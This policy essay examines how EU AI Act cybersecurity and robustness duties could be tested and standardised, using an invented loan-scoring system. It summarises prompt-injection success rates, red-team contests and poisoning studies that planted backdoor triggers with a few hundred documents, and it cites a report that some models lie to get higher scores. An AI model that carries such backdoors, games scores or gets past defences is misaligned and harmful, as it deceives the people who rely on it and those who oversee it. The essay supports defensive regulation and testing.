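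Even the best current models resist a smaller share of attacks when the attacker gets more attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a paper from November 2026, found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the most resistant model and the strongest attacker in the study. It withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% at the largest budget tested.

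Defences outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that launched more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking, changing its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

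Such a filter works because its developers know exactly what must not leave the system. A lender has no equally exact description of a dishonest application, but it can still enforce simple rules outside the model, such as a weekly cap on total lending to new customers.

### Why published rates don't compare

In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's instructions. It failed on an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material such as emails or web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these figures describe OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a real breach. Schneier on Security reports that in the Gray Swan test Anthropic used for Opus 5, attackers beat the same OpenAI model 20.0%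 of the time within 15 attempts.

If a law set the limit at 5% without naming a test, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass twice and fail once.

Developers also choose different things to measure. VentureBeat compared the documents of four companies in 2026. Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings and showed how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts in some of them. OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, based on known attacks. Google published no injection results for the Gemini models in the comparison, and Meta relied on a public set of 97 tasks. A company that tests more thoroughly will usually publish a worse number, so a threshold based on self-chosen tests would penalise careful companies.

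An independent tester removes part of this problem by running the same test on every model, as Gray Swan did for its new public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks ranging from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Differences this large probably reflect real differences between the models, even if the exact figures would change with another set of attacks. A regulator could use such a test to tell very weak systems from strong ones, but a gap between 2.3% and 2.5% means little.

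The 2.3% figure for Gemini 4 Argon is also much lower than the 13% or 34% that follow from the November study, which used larger budgets. The three figures do not conflict, because each test gave the attacker different resources.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how much test results depend on the testers. In a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. Only 1,179 participants, about one in four, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have barely tried, but a provider that hired a random participant as its tester would quite likely receive a clean report on a weak system.

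### How little data it takes to poison a model

Attack B, in which somebody plants false repayment records, needs a different kind of test because the damage happens during training. Experiments on language models suggest that a legal limit on the share of training data from unchecked sources, such as 0.1%, would be the wrong measure.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the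 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A larger clean dataset gave no protection, and a limit on the poisoned share of the data would have allowed more poisoned documents as the dataset grew. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Continued training on clean data weakened the attack somewhat.

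The number 250 isn't a general safety limit either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result concerned gibberish in fairly small models and doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour in a leading model. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this caution with 161 training runs that tried to plant a hidden behaviour in an AI agent. A run counted as successful if the behaviour appeared at least 90% of the time when triggered. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

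These counts can't be assumed to hold for a loan scorer, which learns from tables of figures, but a small number of records could still do a lot of harm there. Suppose the scorer learns from 200,000 past loans, of which 400 come from the targeted district, and 40 of those 400 defaulted, a rate of 10%. If the saboteur adds 100 false defaults there, the rate rises to 140 out of 500, or 28%. The planted records make up 0.05% of all the data, half of what the 0.1% limit would allow.

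Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations of a finished model can miss a planted behaviour that appears only under specific conditions. To find it, an evaluator would have to guess the right phrase or, for the scorer, look closely at the right district.

The provider can test its defences against poisoning more easily than it can test the model. It could mix 100 false records into a copy of the supplier's data and count how many its checks catch. If they catch 98, the true detection rate for similar false records is probably between 93% and just under 100%.

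### What a mathematical guarantee covers

With certified robustness, the provider does not have to choose which attacks to test, because it proves that no alteration to the input below a certain size can change the model's answer. The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved an exact guarantee in 2019.

The provider makes many copies of an application and adds different random noise to each. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, sets its typical size. The model classifies every copy, and the system returns the most common answer. A small change to the application shifts all the noisy copies slightly, but most of the new copies would also have been likely without it, so the most common answer rarely changes.

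Let *p*A be the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and *p*B the share that get the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the alteration is smaller than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

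In the worst case, an alteration of size *r* lowers the first answer's position on the curve by *r*/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The guarantee ends where the two positions meet, and solving for *r* at that point gives the formula for *R*.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the model refuses 90% of the noisy copies of a fraudulent application and approves the other 10%. Then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If the provider measures each entry in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of monthly income is €1,000, overstating income alone by less than €640 won't get the application approved. Neither will altering four entries by just under 0.32 standard deviations each, because the size of a combined change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

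The provider has to estimate *p*A from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are refused, the provider can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 88%, which reduces the guaranteed size to about 0.6. More noise doesn't necessarily help. With σ at 1, the extra distortion might mean that only 70% of copies are refused, and *R* would fall to 0.52. More noise also makes the system less accurate on honest applications.

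An authority could turn this into a legal test, such as the share of applications that the scorer judges correctly with an *R* of at least 0.5. A smarter attacker couldn't invalidate the result, which is a great advantage over an attack success rate. But the guarantee is narrow:

- It says nothing about larger alterations. A fraudster who overstates his income by €700 may or may not succeed.
- It makes little sense for yes-or-no entries, such as whether an applicant has ever missed a payment, or for the wording of a letter.
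- It protects wrong answers as firmly as right ones, so an honest applicant whom the scorer undervalues stays refused.
- It takes the trained model as given, so it doesn't cover attack B. Nor does it cover a break-in or the theft of the model.

The guarantee also applies only to the version of the system that adds noise and takes a majority vote, so it no longer applies if the lender turns that step off to save time.

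### Is the law too vague to test against?

Article 15 doesn't mention certified sizes, success rates or confidence levels. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the article for setting general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. The paper is mainly about robustness, including robustness to deliberate attacks, but its criticism applies equally to the cybersecurity paragraph.

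They argue that nobody can test whether a system is robust without first specifying which aspect of its performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. For the loan scorer, the stable aspect could be the score or the lender's decision. An attack that raises a fraudster's score from 52 to 59 changes the score a good deal, but the lender still refuses him. The scorer would fail a test of stable scores but pass a test of stable decisions.

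Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical systems that use image-recognition models, one to detect kidney cancer and the other to detect signs of tuberculosis. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system against six deliberate attacks, each at three strengths. They tested the tuberculosis system by training it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and trying it on American ones. Each test was reasonable for its purpose but would have been of little use for the other system.

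The standards in preparation haven't solved this, in their view. By 2025 Europe had adopted only one general document on robustness, an overview of methods for neural networks that might be of little use to a provider whose scorer uses decision trees. It sorts the methods into statistical tests, formal proofs and empirical trials. Tamponi and colleagues note that the proofs rest on restrictive assumptions, as the guarantee for the loan scorer does.

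One proposal is to write general standards with shared terms and principles, and supplement them with standards for each field that list the relevant threats. A regularly updated repository would collect good practices, including methods contributed by providers. A credit-scoring standard would help a lot, because it could set a common threat model for loan fraud. The repository is the weaker idea because it would only be informative. Providers would still choose the methods that suited their systems, and Tamponi and colleagues criticize that discretion.

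Their criticism is a convincing argument for detailed standards, but it doesn't show that the law itself is defective. A single article that covers exam marking, border control and lending can't sensibly contain an attack budget. Other laws also require "appropriate" security, and authorities enforce them against companies that fall well short. If Article 15 already applied, an authority could act against a scorer whose provider had never tested any attack. It would be much harder to act against a provider that had tested three attacks but could have tested ten.

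### A threshold, a tested process, or both

A regulator that checks only the process will accept some weak systems. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) map the Act's duties to two kinds of practical check, which they regard as complementary: controls, such as procedures and documents, and tests of how the system behaves. For resistance to attack, however, their check is whether somebody has carried out adversarial testing, and it has no pass mark. The provider of the loan scorer could hire an unskilled tester, file a report with no findings and satisfy the check.

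A regulator that checks only a threshold will also go wrong, because providers will prepare for the attacks in the test. Most of the 12 defences that failed in 2025 had passed the tests their developers chose. A pass mark can also be unfair to providers. Suppose the law allows 1% of attacks to succeed, and the regulator requires that none succeed in 300 attempts. A scorer with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing.

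More attempts make the threshold fairer. With 3,000 attempts, the regulator can allow up to 20 successes and be 95% confident that any scorer that passes has a true rate below 1%. The scorer with a rate of 0.5% would then pass about nine times in ten. A program can submit 3,000 altered applications to a loan scorer in minutes, but testing is expensive when each attempt needs a skilled person or a retrained model, as with poisoning.

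Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(5) as requiring the provider to assess each component separately, such as the training data, the model and its inputs, and to work out the performance of the whole system from the results. That is hard to calculate when a system has several defences. If the scorer and a separate fraud filter each let 10% of attacks through, both together might let through 1%, or as much as 10% if the same attacks get past both. The provider therefore has to attack the complete system as well as its parts.

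The fairest arrangement is to use a threshold as a floor and a tested process for everything above it. The floor would cover attacks that are cheap and well known in the field, under a threat model and a number of tries that the standard fixes. A scorer that approves half of all applications with slightly overstated income should fail, whatever its documents claim. (Where exactly to set the pass mark is a question for the standards.)

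The process would have to look for attacks that the floor doesn't list. At a minimum, a skilled tester who knows how the defences work should try to beat them, and try again after each retraining. The provider should publish the threat model, the number of attempts and the success rate, or at least give them to the lender and the authority. Public contests can supply some of the skill. NIST, whose AI centre worked with Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute on one of them, considers such contests a unique way to assess security under pressure from attackers. But few contestants would spend weeks on a single company's loan scorer without a prize, so small providers would probably have to share a testing service.

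Failing the floor and failing the process should also have different legal consequences. A provider whose scorer falls below the floor has broken the rule, and the authority needn't ask why. If fraudsters succeed with an attack nobody had thought of, the authority should ask whether a competent tester would have found it beforehand and how quickly the provider noticed and fixed the weakness. The provider couldn't use its certificate for passing the floor test to answer either question.

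## What would reliability and resilience standards have to require?

A minimum requirement and a testing process are of little use to a provider until a standard spells them out. For attacks on high-risk AI systems, the European text that comes closest to doing so is a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. It covers Article 15(5), the AI Act's cybersecurity paragraph. CEN and CENELEC are the private standards bodies that the Commission asked to supply the detail of the Act.

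The draft reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule. Germany's standards body, DIN, took comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the final standard on 12 January 2027, though that date may also slip.

Even then, the Commission must check the standard against the law (European Commission, *General FAQ*) and cite it in the Official Journal before providers get a presumption of compliance. By December 2026 it had done this for only one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management (Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports the decision). If prEN 18282 appears on time, the Commission will have less than 11 months to review it before the duties for credit scorers start on 2 December 2027.

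### From circumstances to documentation

The draft takes the provider through a series of steps, starting with the system's circumstances, meaning the assets that need protecting and the conditions in which people use them. Circumstances are short-term, while the environment is long-term. For the loan scorer, a wave of loan fraud in the lender's city would be a circumstance, and the permanent link to an outside supplier of repayment records would be part of the environment.

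The provider then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and links them to one another. For example, if nobody checks the supplier's records, that is a vulnerability, and a saboteur who might plant false records is a threat. The risk depends on how likely the sabotage is and how much damage it would do.

The longest clause, at about 12 pages, concerns measures. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model itself, with a separate part on generative AI. For each of the five main problems the draft sorts measures into the same categories: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. "Control" has a narrower meaning here than usual, since it covers measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time. For the loan scorer, the measures might look like this:

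| Category | Attack A (fraudsters shape applications) | Attack B (saboteur plants records) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Train the model on altered applications | Vet the supplier and restrict who can change records |
| Detect | Flag batches of similar applications | Compare each district's default rate with the previous delivery |
| Respond | Send flagged applications to a loan officer | Stop the retraining and keep the old model |
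| Resolve | Remove the pattern that the fraudsters exploited | Delete the planted records and retrain |
| Control | Cap weekly lending to new customers | Limit how far one retraining can move a district's scores |

These categories are useful because many providers would otherwise stop at prevention. A provider that has trained its model to resist overstated incomes may have no plan for when a fraudster finds the rent trick.

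The testing clause covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and a red-team test of the whole system. It also sets out assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and which events in the system's life trigger a test. The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the acceptance criteria at the end of the clause take up less than a page, which is hardly enough room for separate pass marks for credit scoring, border control and exam marking. Providers will probably have to set most of the pass marks themselves.

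Finally, the provider documents each step and adds the security information to the instructions for use, which the lender receives.

The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so following it wouldn't fix the flawed login page that let an intruder read the model's settings. The provider would need another standard for that, perhaps one written for the Cyber Resilience Act. The measures can be organisational, but the draft's annex on organisational controls only makes recommendations.

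Two principles in the introduction limit how much protection to expect. The first is that no provider can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, so the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. The second lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation.

A standard that requires adversarial training needs to allow exceptions, because requiring the method everywhere would do harm. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, adversarial training made one type of credit model much less accurate.

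 The weakness of the exception is that, for a credit scorer, no outsider has to approve the justification before sale.

### Two kinds of risk in one document

The draft defines cybersecurity risk as the Cyber Resilience Act does, in terms of loss or disruption, with a note that such a risk can "cause harm to an organization". It also includes the AI Act's general, harm-based definition of risk and notes that other EU laws define risk slightly differently.

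The difference is large for the loan scorer. The lender's expected loss from attack A is €100,000 a year. Attack B has a one in 20 chance of causing 300 wrongful refusals, so if the lender earns €400 on a good loan, its expected loss from that attack is 0.05 × 300 × €400, or €6,000. Attack A is therefore nearly 17 times as serious when measured by harm to the organisation, even though only attack B causes wrongful refusals.

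The draft doesn't settle which ranking counts. It sets up no risk management system of its own, and its results "can be considered" in the provider's overall risk process, which is covered by another draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). In standards, "can" expresses a possibility, not a requirement. A provider could therefore list attack A as its largest cybersecurity risk, pass the result on, and then drop the attack from the Article 9 assessment because no applicant gets hurt.

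Attack B is less likely to be overlooked. The definition's main text doesn't restrict whose loss counts, and the overall risk process would catch wrongful refusals anyway. One sentence in the clause on accepting risks could solve the problem, but it would have to state that a provider can't accept a cybersecurity risk merely because the loss falls on an organisation.

### Three other standards

In December 2025, ETSI, Europe's telecoms standards body, adopted an AI security standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. It is based on the UK's voluntary code and, like the code, has 13 principles, which it groups into five phases. Following the standard gives a provider no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, and its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link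 it to any EU law.

ETSI's standard assigns duties to more parties than the AI Act's provider and deployer. The software company would be a "developer" and the lender a "system operator". The supplier of repayment records would be a "data custodian" with its own duty to track and protect its data, which is useful against attack B. Developers that offer customers a programming interface must also protect the system against attacks through it. The standard gives the example of limiting how often customers can query the model, which makes reverse engineering harder.

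The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Organisations *shall* design systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, and *shall* test a recovery plan. The standard only recommends that they use independent security testers, test again after a major update, and make sure that a "known good state" can be restored.

System operators weigh several factors when choosing controls, including cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A lender that tolerates a €6,000 risk would do little about attack B. ETSI's standard does encourage organisations to support "affected entities" after an incident, but it defines them as individuals and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or their decisions. Read literally, this excludes the refused applicants, so it is presumably a drafting error.

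The official scope of ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard published on 14 October 2026, is to provide information about AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is guidance, so it contains no requirements that a provider could pass or fail. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each. prEN 18282 adapts some of its definitions from a draft of the standard.

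ISO27001security's commentary criticises the standard for mostly disregarding accidents and insiders, and for dealing with threats that concern a system's owner more than those that concern users or third parties. For example, the scorer's owner cares about attack A. A security standard written without people in mind can therefore have the opposite fault to Article 9, because it protects the organisation that pays for the security.

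The standard on accuracy and robustness is the furthest behind. The joint draft, prEN 18229-2, went out for comment in late 2025, and the Serbian consultation closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, pointed to prEN 18229-2 as a key reference in its *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide to help providers until the standards are ready.

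The committee then appears to have split the draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 under transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as a new project, Part 5, which began on 4 August 2026, the same day as Part 4, on accuracy. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title above an abstract about transparency, so a provider could buy the wrong document. No draft of the robustness part has been published. The 2025 text was high-level and not specific to any sector, a criticism Tamponi and colleagues made of the planned standards in general.

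| Standard | Status in late 2026 | Use to the loan scorer's provider |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 | Detailed steps for attacks, but few pass marks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | In force since December 2025, voluntary | Duties for the data supplier and a recovery plan |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published in October 2026 | Background on each type of attack |
| prEN 18229-5 (robustness) | Project begun in August 2026, no published draft | None yet |

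### Keeping the scorer working

The missing robustness standard would have to cover reliability, meaning the scorer keeps giving good scores when something goes wrong, whether by accident or on purpose.

**Redundancy** is the remedy that Article 15 suggests, along with "backup or fail-safe plans". Suppose the provider runs the scorer on two servers, each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But both servers run the same model, so a manipulated application that gets a wrong score from one will get the same score from the other. A standard should therefore accept identical copies as protection against breakdowns, but require a different kind of backup, such as a simple table of lending rules, to protect against manipulation.

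A fallback also needs enough capacity. The lender receives 10,000 applications a year, or about 40 per working day. If a loan officer needs half an hour for each, that is 20 hours of work a day, or about three full-time officers. A plan to "switch to manual review" will not work if the lender employs only one. The fallback must also resist attack, because fraudsters who find the loan officers easier to fool could crash the scorer on purpose.

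Drift monitoring means checking whether a system's inputs or results are changing over time. A lender can't measure accuracy promptly or fully, because it finds out only months later that a loan has gone bad and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore has to monitor things it can see at once, such as approval rates.

The monitor also has to track approvals by group. Suppose the lender gets 192 applications a week and normally approves 60%, or 115. About 23 of the applications come from the district targeted in attack B. The planted records cut approvals there from 14 a week to two, and the lender's weekly total falls to 103. The total falls that far by chance about one week in 25, so a monitor that tracks only the total might miss the attack. A fall from 14 to two in the district practically never happens by chance.

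A monitor that detects a fall in a system's performance can't show whether sabotage, a clerical error or a factory closure caused it. For that reason, ETSI's standard covers data drift and data poisoning in a single provision. The European drafts put cybersecurity and robustness in separate documents written by different working groups, so a provider may end up with two monitoring systems for the same signal, or with a gap between them. The two groups would do better to write one monitoring clause and use it in both standards.

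Article 15 requires "consistent" performance but doesn't define it. A standard could define it as a tolerance. For example, no district's approval rate may change by more than 15 percentage points in a month unless the provider has investigated and recorded the reason.

Recovery time needs a more careful definition than it usually gets. In attack B, 12 people a week are wrongly refused, or about 300 in the six months between retrainings. If the provider spots the problem after four weeks and takes two days to restore the old model, the total is about 51. Cutting the repair to two hours would prevent about three of those refusals, while spotting the problem a week earlier would prevent 12. In a shutdown, repair time matters more, because the lender notices immediately and loses €20,000 for each day of repair. A standard that limits only repair time would help the lender a lot and the applicants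 little, so the limit should run from the start of the manipulation, as far as anyone can establish it.

Restoring a known good state also requires the provider to have kept one. Suppose the saboteur plants the records just before the retraining in January 2029, and the provider discovers them in March 2030. The models from January 2029, July 2029 and January 2030 are contaminated. The last clean one dates from July 2028, so the provider must have kept at least its last four versions. That model would be 20 months old and probably less accurate, so the rule-based table may be a better stopgap.

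### The same requirement written twice

The loan scorer specification below is invented, and its numbers are placeholders. It has two versions. The rights version protects only persons. The security version also protects persons and treats security as a separate objective.

| Line | Rights version | Security version | Differs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Resist manipulation that could wrongly refuse, overcharge or expose an applicant | Resist any unauthorised manipulation, shutdown or theft of the scorer | Yes |
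| Losses counted | Wrongful refusals, higher rates, leaked personal data | The same, plus money lost by lenders and time out of service | Yes |
| Minimum level under attack | Catch 95% of test batches of false records that lower a district's scores | The same for records that raise or lower scores, and approve at most 1% of fraudulent test applications | Yes |
| Cost to honest applicants | At most five wrongful refusals for each fraud blocked | The same | No |
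| Retest triggers | Each retraining, a new data supplier, an unexplained fall in a group's approvals | The same, plus a newly published attack or a successful fraud at any customer | Yes |
| Repair deadline | 30 days for a weakness that could harm applicants | 30 days for any exploited weakness or one that could harm applicants, 90 days for others | Yes |
| Reporting | Report harm to applicants and identify those affected | The same, plus a warning within 24 hours of any exploited weakness | Yes |
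| Monitoring | Weekly, by district | The same | No |
| Recovery | Restore a clean model within two days of finding planted records | The same, plus restore service within a day of a shutdown | Partly |

Most lines differ between the two versions, but much of the work is the same, since the provider needs the check on incoming records, the monitor and the stored models in both. The security version mainly adds a test for evasion and a duty to react when only lenders are losing money.

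Suppose fraudsters start using attack A in February against all 20 lenders that use the scorer, taking €83,000 a month from each. Under the rights version, the provider can wait until the July retraining, and each lender loses about €415,000 by then. Under the security version, the provider has 30 days to respond, and each lender loses about €83,000.

The security version carries a risk for applicants, though. A small provider may have only one team of engineers, so meeting a 30-day deadline for fraud could delay its work on wrongful refusals, which have the same deadline. The specification should therefore give priority to weaknesses that harm applicants. It should also require providers to correct unfair scores when they close a loophole such as the rent trick.

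A voluntary standard can set test levels, retest triggers and internal deadlines, but only legislators can oblige a provider to warn an authority within 24 hours. The rights version may be too narrow even for the present law. Article 15(5) doesn't make the duty to resist attack depend on a victim, so a standard that ignored attack A would arguably cover only part of the paragraph, and the Commission would have reason to refuse to cite it for the whole. The scope of a standard under today's AI Act therefore already has to be closer to that of the security version.

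### Who checks, and what it costs

The provider of the loan scorer would check its own compliance with either version. For biometric systems, Article 43 of the AI Act lets a provider choose to assess itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full, but requires a notified body if it hasn't. If the standard is vague and sets few pass marks, a provider could therefore avoid an outside check without having to show much.

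The case for an outside check is stronger for the lines that protect applicants. The lender can demand a test report before it signs the contract, or hire its own testers to try attack A. Applicants don't choose the scorer and never see the contract, and the lender has little reason to pay for a test of attack B on their behalf because it barely notices that attack. If skilled testers are scarce, authorities should have them look for planted records before loan fraud.

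Lenders can't always protect themselves, since a small lender may not understand the report it receives. A reasonable minimum would be outside testing paid for by the provider, with the results going to both the lender and the authority. The testers wouldn't be fully independent, since a provider may not rehire one who finds too many problems.

Suppose an independent test costs €20,000. The rights version requires a test after each of the two retrainings a year, which costs €40,000. If new attacks and frauds trigger four more tests a year, the security version costs €120,000. Split among 20 customers, the extra €80,000 is €4,000 per lender, far less than each lender's expected loss of €100,000 from attack A. With one customer, the extra tests are worth the money only if they prevent at least 80% of that loss.

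A security requirement to retest a system when a new attack is published would weigh most heavily on small providers with few customers. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, partly to find out how start-ups and smaller firms are dealing with the planned standards. A standard could lighten this burden by letting providers skip a triggered test if they can show that the new attack doesn't apply to their system. For example, a scoring system that doesn't use a language model doesn't need a new test each time somebody publishes a prompt injection.

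### Value choices in the definitions

Critics complain that private standards bodies decide questions of value as if they were technical details. They usually mean decisions about pass marks, but the definitions in prEN 18282 also contain such decisions.

The draft defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", the wording of recital 76, while its introduction uses "unauthorised", from Article 15(5). The choice could decide whether a protester wearing patterned glasses counts as an attacker, and an employee who plants false records may fall outside both terms. The draft defines evasion as an attack that alters a system's "correct behaviour". Honest applicants who use the rent trick arguably don't alter correct behaviour, since their original scores were wrong. That result is humane, but it depends on the provider's judgement of what was correct. The note about harm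 to an organisation could also change the order in which a provider repairs its weaknesses.

Engineers probably chose these words to match other documents rather than to take sides, but each choice still affects people who had no part in making it.

The standards process has some safeguards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country can comment during the public enquiry without belonging to the national standards body. ETUC also takes part in the committee's meetings. Independent consultants check whether each clause matches the legal provision it is supposed to support, and the Commission can refuse to cite the resulting standard.

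Checks on draft standards work best when the law is precise. If the Act required providers to count lenders' losses, a reviewer could easily see that a draft left them out. Since the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of security, almost any definition is compatible with it, and reviewers have little basis for objecting to a draft.

Time pressure makes scrutiny harder. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the overdue standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). According to the law firm CMS, the measures cut the number of stages before publication and had a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts, and several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. ETUC reports strict time limits for dealing with comments. A trade union or a debt charity with one volunteer will find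 it harder to keep up than a large software company.

Openness is also a problem. According to a European Ombudsman file, a complainant preparing a report on AI standardisation questioned the Commission about the bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee. DIN sells the German edition of the draft for €149.80, whereas ETSI's standard is free. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have released four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. That reasoning seems to apply to an AI standard once the Commission has cited it, but it doesn't help someone who wants to comment on a draft.

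The process needs engineers, because few others can describe a realistic attack on a loan scorer. The Commission could use its request to the standards bodies to answer the value questions before drafting starts. It would have to specify whose losses count, whether insiders are attackers, and whether a person who corrects an unfair score counts as an attacker. The engineers would then choose the attacks and the tests.
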